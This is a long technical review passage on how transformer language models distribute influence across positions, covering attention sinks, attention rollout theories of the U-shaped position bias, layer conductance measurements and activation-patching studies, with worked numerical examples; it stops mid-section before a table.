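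Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to BOS. Similarly, some heads in BERT attend to SEP when their function doesn't apply.

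Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that the sink also carries a signal. They studied models that process video, audio and text together, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni, and split each head's output into two parts:

oᵢ = aᵢₛvₛ + Σⱼ≠ₛ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The first part comes from the sink s and has the same direction for every attending token, so it acts as a bias that the head adds throughout the text. In their view, this shared direction organises the later computation.

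The researchers reasoned that if the sink only served to switch heads off, heads that attend mostly to it should be dispensable. They removed such heads one at a time and tested whether the soundtrack led the model to describe things that were not in the video. Two heads had similar sink scores (average attention to the sink) of 0.76 and 0.78, but removing one raised accuracy by 0.88 points and removing the other lowered it by 3.43. Removing a third head, with a sink score of 0.88, lowered accuracy by 2.55 points.

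These results rule out a simple rule for deleting heads, but they don't contradict the off-switch view, because a head can be off for 90% of tokens and still be essential for the rest. Gemma's apostrophe head also attends to BOS most of the time, but removing it would matter whenever an apostrophe appeared.

Yoo and colleagues also suppressed the sink by setting the largest coordinate of its key to zero. Accuracy on two video tests fell from 65.79% to 61.31% and from 54.14% to 48.62%. In a second model, video-SALMONN2+, it fell from 56.73% to 51.07% and from 51.71% to 37.76%. The trained models clearly use the sink, but both views predict this drop, because suppressing the key removes the shared signal and also moves the sink's attention to other tokens, which activates inactive heads.

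Rotating each head's output towards the sink's value vector tests the signal more directly. This raised accuracy on the three parts of one benchmark by 0.70, 0.31 and 0.63 points and reduced attention to the sink, so the vector's direction has a small effect. A stricter test would keep all attention weights fixed and change only the sink's value vector. Fesser and colleagues did this in vision transformers and found both kinds of sink, some with value vectors close to zero and others with a substantial shared vector. Both views can also hold for the same sink, because a short, constant vector can bring a head's output close to zero while still adding a small constant.

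### Whether the sink favours an answer

When every input begins with the same token, the causal mask keeps that token's vector at each layer the same, whatever text follows. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed in two vision-language models that the vector hardly varies between inputs. The sink therefore can't contain information about the question, the options or their order, so it can't indicate which answer is right. It could still bias the output slightly towards some tokens, such as the letter A, in the same way in every prompt.

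The sink also affects how much a head takes from the options, but not their relative shares. The ratio of two attention weights is

aᵢⱼ / aᵢₖ = exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ)

and the sink's score doesn't appear in it. If a head gives the first option twice as much attention as the last, it does so with or without the sink. The sink can change the balance between options only indirectly, for example by quieting a head that prefers early options more than one that prefers late ones.

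Zhu and colleagues made the sink, the first token, carry information about the prompt by letting it attend to the whole prompt in a single layer before the model began its answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first token's vector then identified the right prompt out of 500 in up to 97% of cases. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, average accuracy on four text tests rose from 56.20% to 60.86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.03% to 70.78% in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the questions.

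Reduced attention to the sink doesn't by itself explain these gains. The first token lost only 2 points of attention in Llama but 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose accuracy on four image tests rose by just 1.36 points. The experiment shows that researchers can make a sink carry relevant information, unlike an ordinary sink.

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether a model has become less inclined to choose a particular option. Li and colleagues measured that inclination by moving the correct answer from A to D. None of these studies has run that test both with the sink intact and with only the sink's value vector changed. Comparing the two results would show whether the constant signal favours an option.

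## Multiplying attention maps through all the layers

The first token of a text can end up with most of the influence on the output even if no single layer favours it. The causal mask lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the effect accumulates from layer to layer. Two theories from 2026 calculate the accumulated effect by multiplying the attention maps of all layers. Both predict a U shape, in which the two ends of a text influence the next token more than the middle does. Gradients in real models roughly match this prediction. However, this kind of influence differs from accuracy, and neither theory shows that it changes a model's answers.

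### Tracing attention back to the input

An attention weight in layer 0 refers to a token's embedding. In layer 10, the vector at each position already contains information from many other positions, so a weight of 0.3 on the fourth position is no longer a weight on the fourth token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such weights back to the input. The method averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer and then multiplies the layers together:

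P = Rₜ · … · R₂ · R₁, where R = ½A + ½I

Here A is the averaged map of one layer, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream by giving every position a weight of 1 on itself. Rollout computes the share of token j at position i by multiplying the weights along each path from j to i and adding up the products.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a small six-layer transformer with no causal mask that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the coming verb was singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the attention from CLS was 0.29 for the raw weights in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout, but the raw weights in the first layer alone reached 0.69. In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained to classify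 sentiment, the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw weights in the last layer.

The paper also warned that a causal mask biases rollout towards the first tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Later theorists study this bias as a property of the model.

### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose each position divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can see:

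| Attention from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After one layer, position 3 contains a third of each token. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but these positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only token 1, position 2 is half token 1, and position 3 is a third token 1. The share of token 1 at position 3 is therefore

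1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.611

The same calculation gives 0.278 for token 2 and 0.111 for token 3. Token 1 gets the largest value because more paths lead from it to the last position, even though no position gave it more weight than any other visible token.

Now let half of each layer pass straight through the residual path. Position 3 keeps 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of itself and takes 1/6 from each of the others, while position 2 keeps 3/4 and takes 1/4 from position 1. After two layers, the shares are

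- token 1: 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.319
- token 2: 1/6 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.236
- token 3: 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444

The last token now has the largest share and the middle token the smallest, which is a small U shape.

### Why attention alone collapses onto the first token

Wu and colleagues proved what happens when the number of layers grows without limit and there is no residual path. Their quantity is the same as rollout without the identity matrix, although they arrived at it independently. They make two assumptions. The query and key matrices must stay below some fixed size in every layer, and the product of the value matrices must stay bounded however many layers it covers. Under these conditions, the share of the first token approaches 1 at every position, whatever the text says. The share of any later token j after t + 1 layers is at most

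C (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The proof assumes that the vectors and matrices are bounded. The attention scores are then bounded too, so softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least ε. The first token can attend only to itself, so its position never receives content from later tokens. Every other position takes at least a fraction ε of its content from the first position in each layer. The share that comes from later tokens is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − ε in each layer.

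The guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. In a text of n tokens whose scores differ by at most M, the minimum weight is 1/(n eᴹ). For 256 tokens and a score range of 10, the minimum weight is about 0.00000018, which guarantees the first token a share of only 0.000006 after 36 layers. The theorem establishes the limit of attention-only rollout, but not how close a model of ordinary depth gets to it.

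Early tokens also have the most influence under other masks. With sliding-window attention, the first token still dominates as the number of layers grows, because its information reaches later positions over several layers. If the mask lets the first K tokens all attend to one another, those K tokens share the influence.

ALiBi's distance penalty works against the mask. For a finite number of layers, Wu and colleagues show that a token x positions back receives a share proportional, within constant factors, to

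(number of paths) × e⁻ᵐˣ

where m is the slope of the penalty. The number of paths grows with distance while the penalty reduces the weight of each one. After t + 1 layers the product peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1). With 36 layers and ALiBi's steepest standard slope for eight heads, 1/2, the peak is 54 tokens back. With the gentlest slope, 1/256, it is about 8,900 tokens back, so in any shorter text the first token has the largest value. This formula gives a single hump rather than a U.

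### Three forces and a mixing weight

Deep pretrained models don't collapse onto the first token, and their influence profiles, which show how much each position affects the output, usually have two raised ends. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute it to the residual path. They replace the fixed half with a weight λ that differs from layer to layer:

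R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Attention-only rollout has λ = 1, and Abnar and Zuidema's version has λ = 1/2.

For a finite number of layers, three factors provably shape the profile. The causal mask creates primacy because each added layer raises or preserves the total share of the first k tokens, for any k. The residual path creates recency because a smaller λ lowers that share. A positional encoding that favours recent tokens also lowers it.

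The proofs assume that a later position never gives the first k tokens a larger total weight than an earlier position does. A single head can easily violate this assumption, but the averaged maps in the study almost never do. Violations occurred in at most one in a million comparisons for ALiBi models and in 0.42% for RoPE models, and they were tiny.

These forces don't always produce a U. If the positional encoding halves a token's weight for each step back in the three-token example with half mixing, the shares change from 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444 to 0.151, 0.231 and 0.617, which is plain recency. Herasimchyk and colleagues also construct a three-token case that satisfies their own assumptions but gives the middle token 84% of the influence. Whether a U appears depends on the balance between the forces, and therefore depends heavily on the mixing weights.

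They measure λ from the lengths of the vectors in each layer:

λ = (‖X_new‖ + ‖Attn‖ − ‖X_old‖) / (2‖X_new‖)

X_old is the residual stream before attention, Attn is the attention output, and X_new is their sum. The formula is a Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. It averages what attention contributes by itself and what it adds to the existing stream. If the stream has length 10 and the attention output has length 2, λ is 0.17 when they point in the same direction, 0.11 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. All three are far below 1/2.

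### When the collapse happens

Whether a residual path prevents collapse depends on the sum of the mixing weights λ over all layers, as Herasimchyk and colleagues prove under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, all influence again shifts to the first token. If it stays finite, every token keeps some influence at its own position. A constant λ of 0.1 therefore leads to collapse, as does λ = 1/t in layer t, because the sum grows without limit in both cases. With λ = 1/t², the sum never exceeds 1.65 and there is no collapse.

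The three-token example shows the same dependence at finite depth:

| Layers | λ | Sum of λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.502 |

Ten layers with λ = 0.1 give nearly the same profile as two layers with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the profile after ten layers is no longer U-shaped and is close to collapse.

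Any real model has a finite number of layers, so its sum is always finite and the theorem can't be used to classify it as one case or the other. Herasimchyk and colleagues make the same point about their measured weights. The theorem does explain why half mixing, which looks harmless in a shallow model, fails in one with dozens of layers.

### The test on ten models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the three versions of rollout with measured influence in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five models use ALiBi (two BLOOM models, two MPT models and Falcon-RW-7B), four Qwen models use RoPE, and SmolLM3-3B uses RoPE in only some of its layers. They tested each model on three text datasets, for 30 combinations of model and dataset, with 256 tokens per text.

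For the ALiBi models, they set all content scores to zero, so the maps contain only the causal mask and the fixed distance penalties. This is impossible with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys that depend on content. For those models, they measured how much each token contributed to the attention output, including the value vectors and output matrices, and averaged the result over many texts.

They measured influence as the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding. They averaged these lengths over texts and scaled them to sum to 1, which gave a profile of influence across the input. They compared profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across the 30 combinations, the mean distance from the measured profile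 was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 for half mixing and 0.09 for the adaptive version (range 0.02 to 0.19). The adaptive version was closest in every combination.

The two baselines are easy to beat because, at these depths, both put nearly all their weight on the first token. When a rollout puts everything on the first token, its distance to the measured profile equals the average position of the measured influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.62 therefore means that influence is centred about 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile is centred at 0.50, so it would be at least 0.12 away. The adaptive rollout does better than that on average, but its improvement over a flat profile may be far smaller than the drop from 0.62 to 0.09 suggests.

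Longer texts give a more mixed picture. These are the distances for Wikipedia texts:

| Model | Half mixing, 256 tokens | Adaptive, 256 tokens | Half mixing, 2,048 tokens | Adaptive, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B1 (ALiBi) | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B (ALiBi) | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MPT-30B (ALiBi) | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (RoPE) | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
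| Qwen3-8B (RoPE) | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

At 2,048 tokens, half mixing is almost as good as the adaptive version in the two smaller ALiBi models. This is probably because ALiBi attention is mostly local, so 30 or so layers are too few to carry most of the influence back to the start of a long text. In the RoPE models, the adaptive version is still much better.

The result doesn't depend on gradients. When the researchers instead set one embedding at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit, the mean distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The two measures of influence differ by 0.06 on average, so the distance of 0.10 leaves little room for a closer match.

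The agreement depends on how λ is defined. A simpler formula divides the length of the attention output by the combined lengths of that output and the old stream. With this formula, the mean distance rises from 0.10 to 0.24 for the first text collection and from 0.12 to 0.48 for Qwen2.5-72B, but the fit improves in three of the five ALiBi models. The researchers did not fit either formula to the influence profiles, but the choice between them accounts for much of the agreement in RoPE models.

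Massive activations could be a problem for both formulas, because each layer gets one λ based on the total length of the vectors at all positions. For 256 tokens whose vectors have length 20 and whose attention outputs have length 2, at right angles to those vectors, the Shapley formula gives λ = 0.052. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 instead, λ falls to 0.015, although the other 255 tokens mix as before. Qwen2.5-7B has massive activations through most of its layers, so its measured λ may understate how much ordinary tokens mix.

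### Scaling attention up and down

Herasimchyk and colleagues also predicted the effect of an intervention. They multiplied the attention output in every layer by 0.8 or 1.2, left the residual stream unchanged, and measured how much influence the first and last 26 of the 256 positions gained or lost. To predict the change, they put the scaled attention output into the formula for λ and kept the original attention maps. The predictions used no measurements from the altered models.

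Weaker attention should move influence towards the end of the text, and stronger attention should move it towards the start. The measured change was in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons (six models, two factors and both ends of the text), although the confidence interval included zero in four of them.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. With a factor of 0.8, the rollout predicted that the last 26 positions would gain 8.4 percentage points of influence in BLOOM-7B1 and 9.6 in SmolLM3-3B, but the measured gains were 2.3 and 0.9. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the shortfall to later layers, because the prediction holds their attention fixed when it actually changes with their input.

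This experiment is causal evidence that the balance between attention and the residual stream affects the influence profile. It is a weaker test of the adaptive weights, because any rollout with a residual path would predict the same directions of change. The models kept their original top prediction for 83 to 94% of the prompts, so a modest change in the profile often does not change the predicted next word.

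### The U shape before training

The mixing weights come from trained models, so it is unclear how much of the U shape is due to training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) instead derives the profile of a network with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so their scores are close to zero and each position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The attention maps are then larger versions of those in the three-token example.

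RoPE makes no difference at this stage. A random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction remains so after a rotation, so the scores have the same distribution with and without RoPE. This argument doesn't apply to ALiBi, because its fixed penalty favours recent tokens even before training. Chowdhury nevertheless groups ALiBi with methods that adjust RoPE.

For very long texts, the influence has a closed form. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, H the number of layers and α a constant mixing weight. Without a residual path, the density of influence at x is

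ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

A density of 1 is an even share. With one layer the profile is flat. With more layers it rises without limit towards the start of the text. The residual path turns this into a sum over r, the number of layers in which information travels through attention rather than straight up:

ρ(x) = Σᵣ B(r) · (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

The sum runs from r = 1 to H. B(r) is the binomial probability of exactly r attention steps in H layers, when each layer is an attention step with probability α. When r = 0, the path never leaves the last position, which adds (1 − α)ᴴ to the last token's share.

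With 24 layers and α = 0.1, the density is 7.4 at a point 1% of the way into the text, 0.46 in the middle and 0.21 just before the end. The last token alone receives 8% of all influence. The curve falls until just before the end and jumps at the final token, so its lowest point is near the end rather than in the middle.

Chowdhury calls the middle of the context a "factorial dead zone" because of the factor 1/(H − 1)!. That description is accurate only without a residual path, where the density in the middle of a 24-layer network is about 10⁻²⁶. In the example with α = 0.1, paths that combine attention and residual steps raise that density to almost half of what an even distribution would give. Chowdhury acknowledges that such paths raise the density in the middle. In an untrained network, the highest measured influence is about 100 times the lowest.

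The test used an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with 2,048 tokens. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 from it. The Wasserstein distance is more informative, because rank correlation ignores the heights of a curve and almost any steadily falling curve would score well. Removing RoPE hardly changed the profile (the two versions also had a rank correlation of 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 models gave the same general shape.

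The experiment also shows that this kind of primacy can occur without an attention sink. A network with uniform attention has no sink in any layer, but influence still accumulates at the first token. The rollouts for the ALiBi models likewise contain no sinks and still match much of the measured primacy. Chowdhury calls the causal geometry the true origin of attention sinks, but sinks in trained models depend on learned components.

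### What training adds

Chowdhury compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the pretrained version on 200 texts from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. Both showed the U shape. A second set of texts joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The untrained model's profile stayed smooth, but the pretrained model's had sharp peaks every 300 tokens, at the boundaries between excerpts. Only the change of content marked these boundaries, so the model must have learned to react to it. The pretrained model also spread the recency peak over the last 10 to 15% of the text.

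Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps on 50 texts, and such peaks appeared within about 50 steps while the overall U shape remained. The run was too small to show much about the result of full pretraining.

Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the architecture's bias. In the pretrained model, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, ten times as large as before training. The formula for random weights can't explain this increase. Chowdhury suggests that positions in the middle learn more slowly because their gradients are smaller. But all positions share the same attention and MLP weights, so a rule that a model learns from tokens near the ends can also apply in the middle.

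Training data are another possible cause. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight and varied where the match occurred. When its position was random, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly, which is consistent with their theorem. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data placed the match at the first or last position, and the networks needed a positional encoding to learn the bias towards the end. If natural text often has important information at both ends, a model could learn a U-shaped bias from its data in addition to the one it had before training.

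### The charge of circularity

Chowdhury calls the rival theory by Herasimchyk and colleagues partially circular, because it explains a supposedly architectural bias with mixing weights from trained models. The criticism applied to an earlier version of their paper, but the current version still measures the weights in trained models.

The objection is sound as a claim about where the bias comes from, because learned weights can't show what the architecture does without training. The problem is greater for the RoPE models, where the attention maps also come from the trained network. In the ALiBi models, the mixing weights are the only learned part of the calculation.

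The theory's prediction of trained models' profiles isn't circular, because neither the attention maps nor the mixing weights use gradients or any other measurement of influence. The rollout could have failed to match those profiles, and it does fail for Qwen2.5-72B with the simpler definition of λ.

Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of their own model, with uniform attention and the same λ in every layer. This is mathematically correct, and both predict collapse at infinite depth for any constant λ above zero. The main difference is in what they explain. Chowdhury's theory shows that a U shape exists before training, but it places all the recency on one token. The adaptive rollout reproduces the broad recency of trained models, but it uses trained parameters to do so. Neither predicts the peaks at document boundaries, which depend on the text.

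### What rollout leaves out

Averaging over heads can create paths that the model doesn't use. Suppose one head in layer 0 copies information from token 1 to token 2, and a head in layer 1 attends from token 3 to token 2 but ignores what the first head wrote there. Rollout still counts a path from token 1 to token 3, because it tracks how much of each position is passed on, not which features of the vector. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to regression models, therefore interprets its results as propagation through attention, not as an exact account of how the internal vectors change.

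Averaging over texts removes even more information, so the profiles describe a model's general tendency and can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Multiplying averaged maps instead of averaging the products changed the profiles by at most 0.0065 in Wasserstein distance, so the averaging is harmless for describing that tendency.

Both theories also omit the MLPs, which can strengthen or erase the information attention has moved between tokens, and which change the next layer's queries and keys. Layer conductance, a gradient-based method, includes these effects.

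Normalisation can affect position bias too. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) proves that a stack of causal attention and LayerNorm without learned parameters favours recent tokens in the second layer's attention scores. For example, if the first layer averages unrelated tokens evenly, position i holds the average of the first i tokens, and an earlier position j holds the average of the first j. Their dot product is about the same for every earlier j, but the vector at j gets shorter as j grows. After normalisation makes all the vectors equally long, the similarity is √(j/i). For position 100, the similarity is 0.9 with position 81 and 0.5 with position 25, so the more recent position scores higher. With random query and key matrices, as in Chowdhury's untrained networks, this similarity hardly affects the scores. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that their rollout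 predicts influence well without a separate term for normalisation.

The measure of influence needs the most caution. Chowdhury uses the gradient of the sum of all logits, which takes little compute. But this sum changes when every logit rises by the same amount, even though the model's probabilities stay the same. Chowdhury argues that this choice doesn't affect the profile's shape when the weights are random, but the argument may not hold for a trained model. Herasimchyk and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probability of the predicted token.

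Both studies then keep only the length of the gradient. A token that pushes the model towards the right answer can therefore have the same measured influence as one that pushes it away. Neither study tests whether the U shape causes the lower accuracy that models often have for information in the middle of long prompts, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that link to future work.

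## Measuring each layer's effect on the next word

Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the vector at each position, in each layer, contributes to the prediction of the next word, instead of multiplying attention maps. In all four models they studied, the last positions contribute more with every layer, until in the final layer the last position contributes almost everything. This result is compatible with theories in which early tokens gain influence with depth, because those theories describe a different quantity.

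### Layer conductance

Suppose a value inside a network rises from 0 for an empty input to 2 for the real one, and the output equals this value but is capped at 1. At the real input, the gradient of the output with respect to this value is zero, even though setting the value to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Like integrated gradients, layer conductance solves this problem by adding up gradients on the way from the empty input to the real one. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined it for single units inside a network. For text, the empty input can have a zero vector in place of every token's embedding, and this is the baseline Rahimi and colleagues used. The method scales all embeddings up from zero together in small steps. For a given layer and position, the conductance is

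C = Σₖ gₖ · (hₖ − hₖ₋₁)

Here hₖ is the vector at that position after step k, and gₖ is the gradient of the predicted word's score with respect to that vector. In the example with the ceiling, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the conductance is 1. The original definition was slow to compute. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) derives this simpler form and proves that it agrees with the original when the steps are very small.

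The conductances in a layer add up to the difference between the model's score for the real input and its score for the empty one, so every layer divides the same total among the positions. If the last position gains influence from one layer to the next, the other positions must lose the same amount in total.

The zero baseline suits images better than text. Halving a photograph's pixel values produces a darker photograph, but halving a word's embedding has no similarly clear interpretation. In Llama models, normalisation also undoes much of the scaling before the first attention layer, so the steps along the path don't introduce the text gradually. A different baseline could give different profiles.

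Early tests of conductance compared it with the effect of switching off parts of image networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the correlation with this effect was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for a simpler measure, the gradient at the real input multiplied by the unit's value. They note, however, that their test favours the simpler measure. Shrikumar and colleagues found almost identical errors for conductance and a similar shortcut. Conductance has useful mathematical properties, but these tests don't show that it predicts the effect of an intervention better than simpler measures.

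### The same words in every position

Rahimi and colleagues slide a ten-word window through the text one word at a time, and the model predicts the word after each window. The averages for all ten positions therefore cover the same words, except for a few at either end of the text.

A word's position in the window also determines its distance from the predicted word. A word in position 10 comes directly before the predicted word, and the same word in position 1 comes ten words before it. In ordinary text, the nearest words are often the most useful, so some recency would be reasonable rather than a bias. Rahimi and colleagues shuffled all the words of one story, which left neighbouring words no more related than distant ones, and the profiles still had similar peaks at both ends. Words in these positions evidently have a larger effect on the prediction even when they have no special relevance.

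The unscrambled texts were two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts, about 5,900 words in total. The models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and a Llama 3 model, released between 2019 and 2024. A repeat on two texts used windows of 50 words, still much shorter than the prompts in which models overlook information in the middle.

For each model, the profiles from different texts had correlations above 0.99. This is strong evidence that the main shape doesn't depend on the text, but weaker evidence that the details don't, because one tall peak can dominate a correlation. Suppose one profile gives 0.73 to the last position and 0.03 to each of the others, and a second gives 0.66 to the last position, 0.10 to the first and 0.03 to each of the rest. Their correlation is 0.994, even though the second profile gives the first position more than three times as much. The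 problem is greatest in the later layers, where the peak at the end is tallest.

### Recency, primacy and word type

Recency, the share of the last two positions in the window, is about 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers, above the 0.2 expected if all positions counted equally. It rises steadily to nearly 1 in the final layer. Primacy, the share of the first two positions, peaks in the early layers and then declines. It starts above 0.25 in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo but is low throughout in Phi-2. In most layers, primacy is below 0.15, which is less than an even share.

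The primacy bias in early layers does not necessarily mean that the model uses the content of the first words. The first position often becomes an attention sink, and its vector can affect the prediction even if it mainly reduces the output of attention heads. Conductance combines this effect with that of any information the vector contains.

Word type matters mainly in the early layers. Averaged over all ten positions, content words such as nouns and verbs score above an even share of 0.1 there, while function words such as "the" and "of" score at or below it. Both approach 0.1 in the later layers and must equal it in the final layer, because the last position receives the whole share there and each word occupies that position in one window out of ten.

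Rahimi and colleagues also identified the layer where each word's score was highest. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, this layer tended to be early for content words and late for function words. The difference was weaker in Llama 3. Because every word's score ends at 0.1, a score that starts above 0.1 peaks early, while one that starts below 0.1 can peak late simply by rising to that value. This helps to explain the pattern, so this second finding is probably not independent of the first.

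### Why recency rises towards the output

A language model computes the next word from the final vector at the last position. Changing the final vector at any other position does not affect that prediction, so the gradient there is exactly zero. The value of nearly 100% in the final layer follows from this design and would appear even in an untrained network.

The rise before the final layer also has a structural cause. With a causal mask, attention moves information only towards the end of the text. Traced back from the output one layer at a time, influence can therefore only stay at the same position or shift towards the start. This means that influence moves towards the last position as the layers get closer to the output.

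Wu and colleagues, like Herasimchyk and colleagues, study how much each input token contributes to the last position after a given number of layers. More layers give the first token more paths to that position. Rahimi and colleagues instead keep the number of layers fixed and change the layer at which they measure. When they measure at a later layer, fewer layers remain in which information can move.

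Both trends appear in the three-token example from the previous section. The table uses ten layers with even attention and half of each layer passing through the residual path, and it shows how influence on the final vector divides among the positions when measured at different depths:

| Where influence is measured | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
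| After layer 4 | 0.657 | 0.211 | 0.132 |
| After layer 7 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| After layer 8 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| After layer 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this network, 90% of the final vector comes from token 1, but the last position's share rises from 2% in the first row to 100% in the last. The first row shows which tokens the information came from, and the last row shows where it is just before the prediction. A profile from a middle layer is hard to interpret in either way because each position already contains information from several tokens.

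The profile of the earliest layers is therefore the best comparison with the rollout theories, because little mixing has taken place there. In these layers of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, the two ends of the window together account for more than half of the influence, and the six positions in between share the rest. This agrees with the U shape that rollout predicts. Phi-2 fits less well because its primacy is low.

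In rollout, the first positions' share can never increase from one layer to the next. With conductance it can, because that measure includes the MLPs and allows negative contributions. In GPT-Neo, primacy rises and falls across the early layers. Rahimi and colleagues link this to the model's alternation between local and global attention. But GPT-Neo's local layers reach back 256 tokens, so in a ten-word window both kinds of layer can attend to every word. Any effect of the alternation must therefore come from what the two kinds of layer learned rather than from the 256-token limit.

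Some rise in recency is almost inevitable, so the layers where it occurs are more informative than its direction. A steep rise between two layers suggests that much of the relevant information reaches the last position at that point, though the profile doesn't identify which words the information came from.

### Following one word to the last position

Interventions can track where a model holds information about a particular word. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" In the early layers, information about the month is at the position of "August". Replacing the vector there with one for another month changes the answer, but only up to about layers 15 to 17. By then, attention has copied the month to the last position.

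Just before the MLP of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could instead change the month at the last position by replacing only the small part of the vector that represents it. When they inserted "October" from another question into "two months after April", the model answered "December". Such replacements worked almost every time before the MLP, but their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points after it, because the model had begun to combine the month with the number. For the August question, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

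In layer 10, a positional profile would show August's influence at the word's own position. In layer 17, it would show much of the same influence at the last position, as recency, although the answer depends on August just as much in both cases. From layer 18 onwards, the last position can't easily be matched to a single word, since 14 comes from two words together.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) found a similar handover in three 32-layer models. They asked the models for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough and "Rome" if it came in the top third of the layers.

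The researchers also replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens with random ones of the same length. On the capital questions, the models did as well as usual when they did this in roughly the top 30% of layers. On simple sums, a model trained for mathematics did as well as usual only when they did it in the top 10%. When they removed attention from that model's upper layers, its accuracy on the sums fell to chance. The layer at which earlier positions stop mattering therefore depends on the task, and a profile from ordinary next-word prediction may not apply to arithmetic or to questions about a long document.

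Researchers can test whether information has moved from a word to the last position by changing that word, then restoring the original vector at a single position and layer. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, the information either has not moved on or can still be fetched from there. If restoring it at the last position brings back the answer, the information has already arrived. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied this test to stories about family relations and found that longer chains of relations generally led models to start combining information across tokens in earlier layers. Rahimi and colleagues made no such changes, so their profiles show how sensitive the prediction is to each position but don't establish what would happen without the information there.

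### Layer normalisation as a source of recency

Information can reach the last position even if no head prefers recent tokens. In the three-token example, every head attends evenly. Some heads do prefer recent tokens, though, and normalisation can contribute to this by letting the similarity between neighbouring positions affect the attention scores (see the previous section).

The proof in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* covers a very simple network with one head per layer, no MLPs and no positional encoding. The inputs are random vectors, and each normalised vector serves as query, key and value. The researchers also simulated sequences of ten vectors and calculated how often the nearer of two earlier tokens received the higher attention score. A value of 0.5 means no bias. Layers count from 0:

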